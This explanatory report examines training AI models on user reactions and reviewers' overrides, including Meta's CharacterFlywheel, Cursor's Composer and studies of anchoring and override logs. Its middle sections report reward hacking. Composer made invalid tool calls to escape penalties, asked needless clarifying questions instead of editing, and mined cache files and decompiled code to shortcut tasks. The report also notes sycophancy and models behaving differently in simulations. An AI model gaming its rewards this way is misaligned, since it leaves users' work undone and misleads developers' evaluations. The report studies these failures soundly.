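CharacterFlywheel, Meta's project for social chatbots, gave user reactions a smaller part in training. It produced 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its objective throughout was engagement, which the team measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which a person uses the characters, and depth is the amount of use among people who use them at all. Neither measure distinguishes a rewarding conversation from a habit the user would like to break, so a better result means only more use.

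The main reward came from a model trained on annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict how users would react, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. They concluded that four biases made these user-signal models unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning.

One problem is delayed feedback. Users often don't react to a clarifying question but give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs favours long answers over questions that would have improved them. Another problem is the ending bias also seen in the heart experiment. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias with the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

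The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions well by recognising the type of conversation, without assessing the quality of the reply. Finally, the predictions depended too much on the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who was already delighted may well approve of a mediocre reply, which trains the reward model to score the user's existing mood.

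The project's clearest failure, however, involved the reward based on annotators' judgements. Before releasing a version, the team used the preference model to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. Version 12 won 70.7% of these comparisons on users' requests, but only 43.7% on internal testers' requests. The team released it in November 2024, and in a seven-day A/B test engagement depth fell by 2.9% while breadth hardly changed. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the training had exploited peculiarities of the reward model that didn't match what users wanted.

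| Version | Preferred on users' requests | Preferred on internal requests | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The team then adopted a ceiling of 65% for these win rates, with 60% as the ideal. Its own results support the ceiling only weakly. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' requests and still brought large gains, although Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 all stayed within it. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 better, at 27 points compared with no more than 11 for any other version in the table. But with only one clear failure, either warning sign could be a coincidence.

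The team also limited user signals to helping rank replies. For each request, a model generates several replies and the reward models score them. If the best reply scores high enough, it becomes an example for supervised fine-tuning. The predicted chances of a thumbs-up and of a continued conversation contribute to this ranking, so they can influence which existing replies the next version imitates. The later reinforcement learning doesn't use them as rewards, so it doesn't push the model towards ever higher predicted approval.

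This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Meta's heart experiment also picked the best of four replies, and it still produced the farewells. It repeated the selection over roughly 10,000 training steps, so the model's behavior could shift a little further each time. How much the risk falls probably depends on how often a company repeats the selection and how much weight it gives the other scores.

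Removing a bias from the reward may not be enough either. In one experiment, the CharacterFlywheel team deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so an emoji could not directly earn a higher score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team explains that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. They now clean those conversations too, a form of curation that a company thinking only about clicks might overlook.

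### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first trained on live reactions with its autocomplete, for which Jackson and colleagues give a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%, so training favours making no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on edits elsewhere in the file. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

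In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning. Composer can read files, run commands and change many parts of a program, so there is much more for users to judge. One cycle takes about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version's work.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turn the users' responses into rewards.
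3. Training adjusts the model's weights towards behaviour with higher rewards.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of coding tasks from the work of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the version to users and starts again.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The large volume is necessary because each reaction carries little information. In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and 12 attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success is 0.25 above it and each failure is 0.75 below it. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt. If the user is unhappy, the model may have worked badly or the task may have been very hard, and one reaction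 isn't enough to tell which.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The announcement gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the two smaller changes are hard to assess. Cursor also trains on reactions like these, so they are less independent as evidence, as with OpenAI's A/B test. However, an edit that stays in the codebase has been through at least some use or inspection, unlike a heart.

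### Two loopholes in the reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples could not earn it a negative reward.

Suppose Composer succeeds at a hard task one time in five, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. The average reward for a real attempt is then −0.6. Cursor originally discarded examples with broken calls, so those calls received no reward or penalty. Training made failed attempts less likely but didn't discourage broken calls, so broken calls became relatively more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

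The autocomplete's reward was also zero when it did nothing, but in that case the choice was intentional. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, whereas an agent that does nothing when asked to fix a bug leaves the user's problem unsolved.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking them. The share of responses with edits began to drop sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, after which the rate stabilised.

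Cursor's reward encouraged clarifying questions because it penalised only written code. This is the reverse of the delay bias that Nie and colleagues found, in which thumbs-up ratings discouraged such questions because users rewarded only the final answer. Neither reward measured whether the question had helped.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they have work to finish, so each hack alerts developers to a problem, much as a bug report would.

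Cursor's examples give this argument little support. Both hacks developed while real users were providing the feedback, and both raised the reward because it left out something those users cared about. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring editing rates, and it does not say that user complaints exposed either problem. In its announcement, Cursor adds, correctly, that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but reward hacking occurs where the reward fails to do so.

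Engineers also find hacks in simulations. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose main reinforcement learning took place in simulated sessions. Monitoring showed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team added rewards to correct such habits.

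Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives more striking examples from May 2026. In some simulated tasks, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. Once, it found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. These shortcuts raised the model's score without it doing the work the task was meant to teach. Cursor found them with automated monitoring tools.

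OpenAI's experience gives Cursor's argument better support. Within days, feedback from the whole user base helped reveal a problem that the automatic tests and the small A/B test had missed. But the users in that A/B test had liked the same model, so user reactions don't reliably expose a problem early enough for a company to prevent it. Meta's users even rewarded the hack by giving the aggressive version the most hearts.

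A more modest version of the argument is convincing. Live logs contain reactions that the reward doesn't use, and engineers can consult them when they suspect a problem. A simulation contains only the checks that its builders thought to include. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently in it. Live training avoids that mismatch. But users can only expose problems they can see, and a programmer will notice missing code sooner than a subtle bug.

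### Cursor's later accounts

Live training plays a fairly small role at Cursor, according to the same interview. Cassano says it is inefficient at present because expensive processors sit idle while Cursor waits for fresh reactions. The model must also be good before live training starts, since people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation and relies on live users for further improvement. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped run the training, adds that customers receive the model's bad attempts in live training, whereas bad attempts in simulation only waste some computing time.

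Cursor attributed the improvement in Composer 2.5 to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, and written hints that target particular mistakes. Its announcement doesn't mention real-time reinforcement learning. This omission doesn't show that Cursor had abandoned the method, but it leaves the March A/B test as the main published evidence for Composer's gains from it. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk later that year, Robinson (2026) presented user feedback as one part of a larger system in which tests and task generation also have to improve.

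In March, users typically responded within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours at a time, so feedback will arrive less often but will concern a complete result. The reward would then better reflect the purpose of the work, but it would be harder to tell which of hundreds of steps caused a failure, and the cycle would take longer. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build.

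### How the four compare

All four accounts come from the companies themselves, and none compares live signals with the same amount of checked feedback. They are therefore better evidence of how direct training goes wrong than of whether it beats training on curated data.

| Deployment | What the signal mainly reflects | What held it in check | How the company noticed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
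| Hearts at Meta AI | Warmth, often at the end of a chat | Helpfulness and safety rewards, applied to separate requests | Researchers read replies and counted farewells |
| Thumbs in ChatGPT | Whether the user liked an answer | A main reward that the update had weakened | Early use and feedback after the full release |
| CharacterFlywheel | Whether the user liked a reply or kept chatting | A reward based on annotators' choices, with user signals only in ranking | Engagement fell in an A/B test of version 12 |
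| Cursor's Composer | Whether the user kept the work or complained | Tests before each release | Monitoring showed fewer edits |

Cursor's signal comes closest to measuring whether a task was finished. GitHub's *The road to better completions* uses a related measure for Copilot autocomplete and reports that users accepted and kept 20% more characters, with a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting what users keep excludes suggestions they accept and then delete. For the mail-order company, a comparable signal would be that the customer received the refund and didn't have to write again. That would be better evidence of a solved problem than a thumbs-up for a polite promise, although it wouldn't detect a refund that the company should not have paid.

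Training still needs other rewards even when the user signal is closer to the task, as the broken tool calls show. Those rewards need to apply to the same answers as the user signal and carry enough weight to override it. Meta's helpfulness reward did not apply to the same answers in the heart experiment, and OpenAI's main reward apparently carried too little weight.

Measurements that the training had not directly optimised also revealed the failures. The preference model scored Version 12 higher than the neighbouring versions on users' requests, and only the A/B test showed that people were using it less. At Cursor, the share of responses with edits revealed the problem, and at Meta AI, the frequency of a single word did. Testers' unease gave OpenAI a similar warning before release, but OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable ratings.

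## What a reviewer's override records and what it leaves out

Clerks can look up an order and check the refund rules, which most customers can't do, so a clerk's override is usually better evidence of a wrong draft than a customer's thumbs-down. But clerks can only override drafts the company sends them, and their decisions also depend on how much work a correction takes, what the draft suggests and how much time they have.

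### Drafts that nobody reviews

So far, the mail-order company's clerks have read all 1,000 drafts. Suppose the clerks now read only the 300 drafts in which the model has least confidence, and the company mails the other 700 straight to customers. If the 300 include 70 of the 100 wrong drafts, the other 30 wrong drafts go out with no override recorded. The model was confident in those 30, so the company gets no corrections for the mistakes it is least likely to suspect.

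The override rate also overstates the share of drafts that are wrong. Clerks who made no mistakes would override 23% of the drafts they saw, although only 10% of all drafts are wrong. The company can fix much of this by also sending the clerks a random tenth of the 700 confident drafts and counting each of those 70 ten times, much as search engineers give more weight to clicks on results that few people examine. On average the sample would contain three wrong drafts, which gives the correct estimate of 30 among the 700, but a sample this small could easily contain one or six.

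### The outcome of the unsent letter

Even if the clerk reviewed every draft, the company would never learn how customers would have reacted to the drafts the clerk replaced. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the general problem using bail decisions. A court can find out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge chooses whom to release, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and their record is a poor guide to what the others would have done.

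D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the same problem at a company that made very small loans. When an officer granted a loan that the model would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record which was right, but when an officer refused a loan that the model would have granted, there was no repayment record to check.

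Suppose there are 150 such refusals among 1,000 applications. The data don't show how many of those applicants would have repaid, so the officers could have turned away anywhere from 0 to 150 good borrowers, and the model would have made bad loans to the rest. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows this range with a randomised trial, in which some officers see the model's advice and others don't. The trial can measure whether the advice improves the officers' decisions. It still gives only a range for a model that decides alone, but a narrower one than comparing the model with a single group of officers would give.

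This gap does little harm for many of the mail-order company's letters. Company policy settles whether the kettle customer had to return the kettle, so an expert can judge the unsent draft without knowing how the customer would have reacted. The gap matters when the right answer depends on a prediction. Suppose a draft offers an unhappy customer a €10 discount and the clerk deletes the offer. If the customer never orders again, nobody can know whether the discount would have changed that. A gold set wouldn't help, because the experts who labelled it would also be guessing.

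### One click to approve, minutes to correct

Approving the kettle letter would have taken one click, while correcting it took two and a half minutes. A clerk who is unsure about a draft therefore has a reason to approve it, and the log records that approval the same way as a confident one.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly from an AI system, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

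Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. They also made fewer wrong overrides, which slightly outweighed the missed errors, so their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. In a regression that controlled for personal characteristics, the difference in accuracy disappeared but the drop in corrections remained. The extra work changed what people recorded without making their decisions less accurate overall.

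At the mail-order company, a drop in the rate of wrong overrides would affect more drafts than an equal drop in the catch rate, because 900 of the 1,000 drafts are right. If extra work lowered both rates by one percentage point, clerks would miss one more wrong draft but leave nine more right drafts alone. The company could still be worse off, since a wrong refund deadline may cost it more than nine needless edits. To avoid this tradeoff, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

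The kind of error mattered far more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a fine point of those rules, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Hard cases therefore led to both missed errors and wrong overrides.

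Attitudes to AI were the best predictor of accuracy. People sceptical of AI and automation made more wrong overrides than enthusiasts, but they missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. However, more than half of the suggestions participants judged were wrong, which favours sceptics. Where nine in ten drafts are right, sceptics' extra wrong overrides could cancel out their advantage. The researchers measured these attitudes for only 1,230 participants and could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference.

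Money had no consistent effect. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%, which may have been too small or too unlikely to change how they worked. Money did have an effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), a series of experiments in which participants could decline to answer. They were more likely to decline when money was at stake, with or without AI advice, although seeing the advice made them less likely to decline even when it was wrong. Many review screens have no option to decline, so a clerk who doesn't know whether a draft is right must still approve or override it.

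### How the draft shapes the correction

Clerks who do correct a draft may still end up close to it. This is anchoring, the pull of a suggestion already seen on the judgement that follows. For numerical answers, researchers often measure it by the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a clerk would have offered €10 for a late delivery but sees a draft offering €30 and settles on €20. The weight the clerk gave the draft is (20 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the clerk ignored the draft, and 1 means the clerk adopted its figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites an average weight of about 0.3 from general research on advice, and 0.54 from a study of family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk.

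Giving the draft some weight is reasonable, because good advice should change people's minds. But the log contains only the final €20, which is a problem for training. The company never sees the €10 the clerk would have offered without the draft, so it can't tell how much of the final figure is the clerk's own judgement.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much such a pull can distort a test of the model. In the study, 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, assigning themes to quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, five people labelled each of 200 quotations about health and vaccination in New York, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

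A majority of five people agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. All five agreed with 8% of the labels without suggestions, and with 38% when the screen had already highlighted the suggestions. The suggestions saved no time, but people who saw them felt more confident in their answers.

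The team then used F1 to score GPT-4 against each set of human labels. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of all correct labels that the model finds.

| Human labels used as the answer key | GPT-4's average F1 | F1 on the label with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Made without suggestions | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Made with GPT-4's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.76 |

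GPT-4's labels were identical in both comparisons, so the whole gain of up to 0.56 came from the change in the answer key. The number of quotations in which the majority found that a speaker had based a vaccination decision on data also rose, from four without suggestions to 19 with them.

These figures don't prove that the assisted labels were worse. The themes were open to interpretation, people working alone often disagreed, and a suggestion may have pointed them to a theme they had overlooked. The experiment had no expert answer key to settle this. Either way, a company can't use such labels to measure the model's quality, because the model helped to produce them. Approved and lightly edited letters have the same problem, so they can't replace a gold set.

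An earlier experiment on a more factual task found that suggestions influenced people less. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, asked 18 clinicians, most of them still in medical school, to mark medical terms in patient notes and link each to a standard vocabulary. When the software filled in a wrong label, the median participant accepted it 17% of the time. Individual rates ranged from 8% to 58%, and the participants who accepted the most wrong labels had not been worse at the task beforehand. In one note about a persistent cough, ten participants accepted a label for "persistence" that meant mental perseverance.

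The clinicians were also less likely to add terms the software had left out. When some terms were already filled in, they found 58% of the more difficult remaining terms, while those who started from an unmarked note found 74%. Each group had only three to five people, so the exact difference is uncertain. If clerks behave the same way, their overrides will record false sentences in a draft more reliably than missing ones, such as a warning that a refund takes ten days.

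Asking reviewers to do more research may not remove the pull of a model's answer. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. Participants were more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. In a second experiment, some participants read arguments for both possible answers before they questioned the model. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

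### Less time to decide

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether more time helps people reject a wrong suggestion. The researchers trained 47 people to predict from a student's background and habits whether the student would pass a course. The participants then made more predictions after seeing an AI system's answer, which the researchers had sometimes deliberately reversed. People rejected these false answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

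A second experiment with 479 people showed that time alone was not enough. The most telling cases were those in which the AI system was wrong and also had low confidence in its answer:

| Condition, with 25 seconds per case | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI answer shown | 61.8% |
| AI answer shown | 37.5% |
| AI answer shown, with a note that its confidence was low | 43.8% |

All three groups had the same time for these cases, so the large gap between the first two rows comes from seeing the wrong answer. The note helped a little. But across all cases, the groups with and without AI answers were about equally accurate, because the tendency to follow the AI helped people when it was right. A firm that measures only overall accuracy could therefore miss a sharp fall in the share of AI errors its reviewers catch.

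Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI estimate and made their errors larger, but it did not make these switches more frequent. The team notes that earlier findings on time pressure are mixed, and that in some studies people in a hurry relied less on automation.

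More time can also lead to more wrong overrides. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer were better at resisting wrong AI advice but also rejected more correct advice. The experiment did not assign deliberation times, so people may have spent longer on cases that confused them. Beck and colleagues similarly found that participants who spent more time on the task missed fewer errors but made more wrong overrides.

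### Careful and hurried clerks

Time pressure can therefore change the override log even when the model stays the same. Suppose the mail-order company's clerks work carefully in October and overturn 60 of the 100 wrong drafts and 27 of the 900 right ones. In December the queue is long, and with an identical set of drafts they overturn 30 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones.

| | Careful clerks | Hurried clerks |
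|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts overridden | 60 | 30 |
| Right drafts overridden | 27 | 9 |
| All overrides | 87 | 39 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 69% | 77% |
| Drafts approved | 913 | 961 |
| Wrong drafts among those approved | 40 (4.4%) | 70 (7.3%) |

The approved letters in December include 70 wrong ones, up from 40. A manager who sees only the log may still conclude that the model has improved, because overrides fell by more than half. Checking a sample of the overrides would strengthen that impression, since a larger share of them is justified in December. If the company uses the approved letters for supervised fine-tuning, it will train the model to repeat the errors in the wrong ones.

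The company can calculate the model's error rate from the override rate only if it knows how its clerks behave. If e is the share of wrong drafts, c the catch rate and w the share of right drafts that clerks override, then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Solving for e gives (override rate − w) / (c − w). For October this is (0.087 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 10%, which is correct. But if the company applies October's values of c and w to December's override rate of 3.9%, it gets (0.039 − 0.03) / 0.57, or 1.6%. It would think the model had become six times as reliable when the model had not changed. To avoid this, the company would have to measure c and w again whenever the clerks' working conditions change, for example by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue.

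Even the careful clerks' overrides underrepresent the model's hard errors. If the clerks catch 80% of the 60 obvious errors and 30% of the 40 hard ones, close to the rates Beck and colleagues measured, they correct 48 obvious errors and 12 hard ones. Hard errors then make up only 20% of the corrections, though they are 40% of the model's mistakes. Of the 40 wrong drafts the clerks approve, 28 contain hard errors. Training on this log will mostly teach the model to avoid obvious errors, and repeated retraining can widen the gap.

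### Are overrides right?

The wrong drafts are known in the example, but real firms have to find out whether their reviewers' overrides improve on the model's suggestions. Two large field studies reached opposite conclusions. Both concern scores that helped people make decisions, rather than written drafts, but they followed the results of real decisions over several years.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. They compared 445 managers and judged the quality of hires mainly by how long new employees stayed, because replacing and training staff was expensive.

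Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate was associated with 6% to 7% shorter employment, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour where the firms recorded it, though these managers may have been looking for productive workers rather than loyal ones.

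This study also faced the selective labels problem, since nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The researchers partly addressed it by looking at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

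The main weakness is that the data don't record job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where such a misreading is less likely. So the evidence is fairly strong that these managers overruled the test too often, although some of their exceptions may well have been right.

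The opposite result comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer model gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate some of the highest-scoring reports. The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had done.

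The staff often went against wrong scores, although they could not see the correct ones. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of reports whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The system marked some reports for mandatory investigation, and skipping one of these required a supervisor's approval. The staff investigated 66% of all marked reports and 57% of those marked by mistake, so they rejected some false alarms but followed more than half.

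The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a decision was right. The outcomes of investigations are a second check. Among the investigated reports in the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others. These outcomes are known only for reports that the staff chose to investigate.

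De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why the staff succeeded. The staff could hear the caller and read the original records, which were correct even where the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed. The researchers could not test either explanation, and they leave open whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well.

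The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. The hotline staff were correcting a score that a fault had made wrong, using information the model should have had. The hiring managers were overruling a test that worked, often based on their own impressions. At the mail-order company, an override based on the order record is more like the hotline case, and one based on a clerk's feeling about what will please a customer is more like the hiring case. The log needs to record the basis for each override, because the edited letter may look the same either way.

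The value of overrides also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the company improves its model until only 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the careful clerks work as before. They still catch 60% of the wrong drafts, now 12, and still overturn 3% of the right ones, about 29. The share of justified overrides falls from 69% to 29%, so most of the corrections the company could train on would replace a right answer.

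## Turning overrides into a curated feedback set

A company that wants to train a model on its clerks' overrides has to work out which were justified and what the model could learn from each. It first records every override in enough detail to judge it later, sorts the changes by cause, and asks a second person to judge a sample. It then settles disagreements, removes repetitions, limits how much any one clerk or type of case contributes, and notes which version of its guidelines applied. Airbnb has published results from two systems that include several of these steps. But an experiment at Meta suggests that training can work despite a good deal of disagreement between reviewers.

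### What to record

The mail-order company should store the model version and a code identifying the clerk, in addition to the draft, the final text, the clerk's reason and the time spent. It should also keep everything the software passed to the model, which is the easiest part to lose. If an order's status changed an hour after the model wrote its draft and the company kept only the latest status, nobody can tell whether the model failed to use the right information or never received it.

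*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed log for a chatbot that answers questions from NVIDIA's staff. The chatbot sends each question to one of seven specialised components, rewords it and searches company documents. The log records these intermediate steps. In the first three months after release, staff gave 495 answers a thumbs-down. The team traced 26 of them (5.25%) to the wrong choice of component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In a sample of 250 complaints, about 3.2% came from bad rewording. In one case, the software changed "RESS planning team" to "Resource Planning team", but RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services.

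The staff saw only a wrong answer in both cases, and Shukla and colleagues found that users' comments sometimes missed the real cause. The two faults need different repairs, so the team needed the intermediate steps to choose the right repair. NVIDIA also had to remove personal information from the questions and answers. The mail-order company would have to do the same with names and addresses, but should keep details such as the delivery date, which is needed to check a refund deadline.

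### Five causes of an override

One letter can contain changes with different causes, so the company should sort individual changes rather than whole letters. Jeong and colleagues split clinicians' edits into the smallest changes that each serve a single purpose. The kettle letter contains two such changes: the deleted return request and the added voucher.

| Cause | Example | Proper use |
|---|---|---|
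| Model error | The draft asks a customer to return a cheap damaged kettle | Train on the correction |
| Changed policy | The draft gives a 30-day refund period, which the company cut to 14 days yesterday | Update the rules the model receives, and withdraw old training examples that contradict them |
| Personal taste | The clerk changes "Kind regards" to "Best wishes" | Leave it out, or use it only for that clerk's own drafts |
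| Information the model lacked | The clerk adds a voucher that a colleague promised by phone | Remove the addition from the training text, and give the model access to phone notes |
| Reviewer error | The clerk replaces the right refund period with an outdated one | Leave it out, write to the customer again and tell the clerk |

The model may not have received the rule about damaged goods either. But it can learn that rule from training, unlike a colleague's phone promise to one customer, because the rule applies to every cheap item that arrives broken.

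The text of a change is often not enough to identify its cause. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) lists corrections to names, drug doses and the side of the body in medical notes, and cases in which a clinician changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit. Many of these look like model errors, but if the patient never mentioned the emergency department in the recorded conversation, the clinician was supplying information the model lacked. Someone has to compare each change with the model's inputs to tell which it was.

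Taste is just as hard to separate from a shared standard. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians said that a note "shouldn't read like a transcript" and that drafts were "too wordy and paragraphy". Many gave similar reasons, so a model could reasonably learn to write shorter, more formal notes. The mail-order company can look for the same pattern in its log. If most clerks shorten the apology, they are following an unwritten house style, but a sign-off that only one clerk changes is probably a matter of taste.

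Jeong and colleagues automated the sorting with GPT-5.5 and compared its labels with experts' judgements. For drafts by one of their three models, GPT-5.5 and clinicians agreed on whether the model's inputs supported a change in 78% of cases. GPT-5.5 and the experts agreed on whether a change reflected personal preference in only 13 of 25 cases, about what a coin toss would give. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

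For two of the three models, removing the changes labelled as personal gave the best-supported summaries. But the models then moved less towards what clinicians would have written, so some of the discarded changes were probably useful. A company whose labels for personal taste are this unreliable may do better to keep the doubtful changes in training, as long as they are factually correct.

The mail-order company's careful clerks made 87 overrides in October. Suppose that each contains one change. Of the 60 that corrected wrong drafts, 40 fix model errors, 12 apply the new refund period and 8 add information the model lacked. Of the 27 that changed right drafts, 20 reflect taste and 7 are clerks' mistakes. The company can put the new refund period into the model's instructions, which is faster than training and easier to reverse. After sorting, only the 40 fixes to model errors are left for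 training, fewer than half of the overrides.

### A second judgement

No clerk gives "my own mistake" as the reason for an override, so the company needs a second reviewer to find the seven errors. This reviewer shouldn't know what the clerk decided, because that could anchor their judgment. The company can show them the draft and the clerk's version, unlabeled and in random order, and ask whether each is right.

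The sample should include approved letters, because 40 of October's 913 approvals were wrong. A random 100 approvals would contain only about four errors, so random sampling is a slow way to find them. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe a faster method they used at the language-learning company Duolingo. Characters in its app speak short sentences, and labels show which characters each sentence suits. Some sentences, for example, need a speaker who is an adult or who eats meat. About 195,000 sentences had labels of uneven quality, and that was too many to relabel.

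The team had a language model label part of the collection. They then selected about two sentences where the model disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. One trained annotator per language relabelled these sentences without seeing the model's answers. A senior expert checked a random sample of the new labels and some that still differed from the model's.

This finds more errors per hour, but the selected cases don't represent the whole collection, so the company still needs a random sample to estimate how often its clerks are wrong. The method also misses errors that the model and the clerks share. If both apply an outdated refund period, they agree, and the letter is unlikely to reach the second reviewer.

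Simple agreement rates make reviewers look more consistent than they are, because most drafts are right. Two reviewers who each overrode a random 10% of drafts would agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of drafts, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

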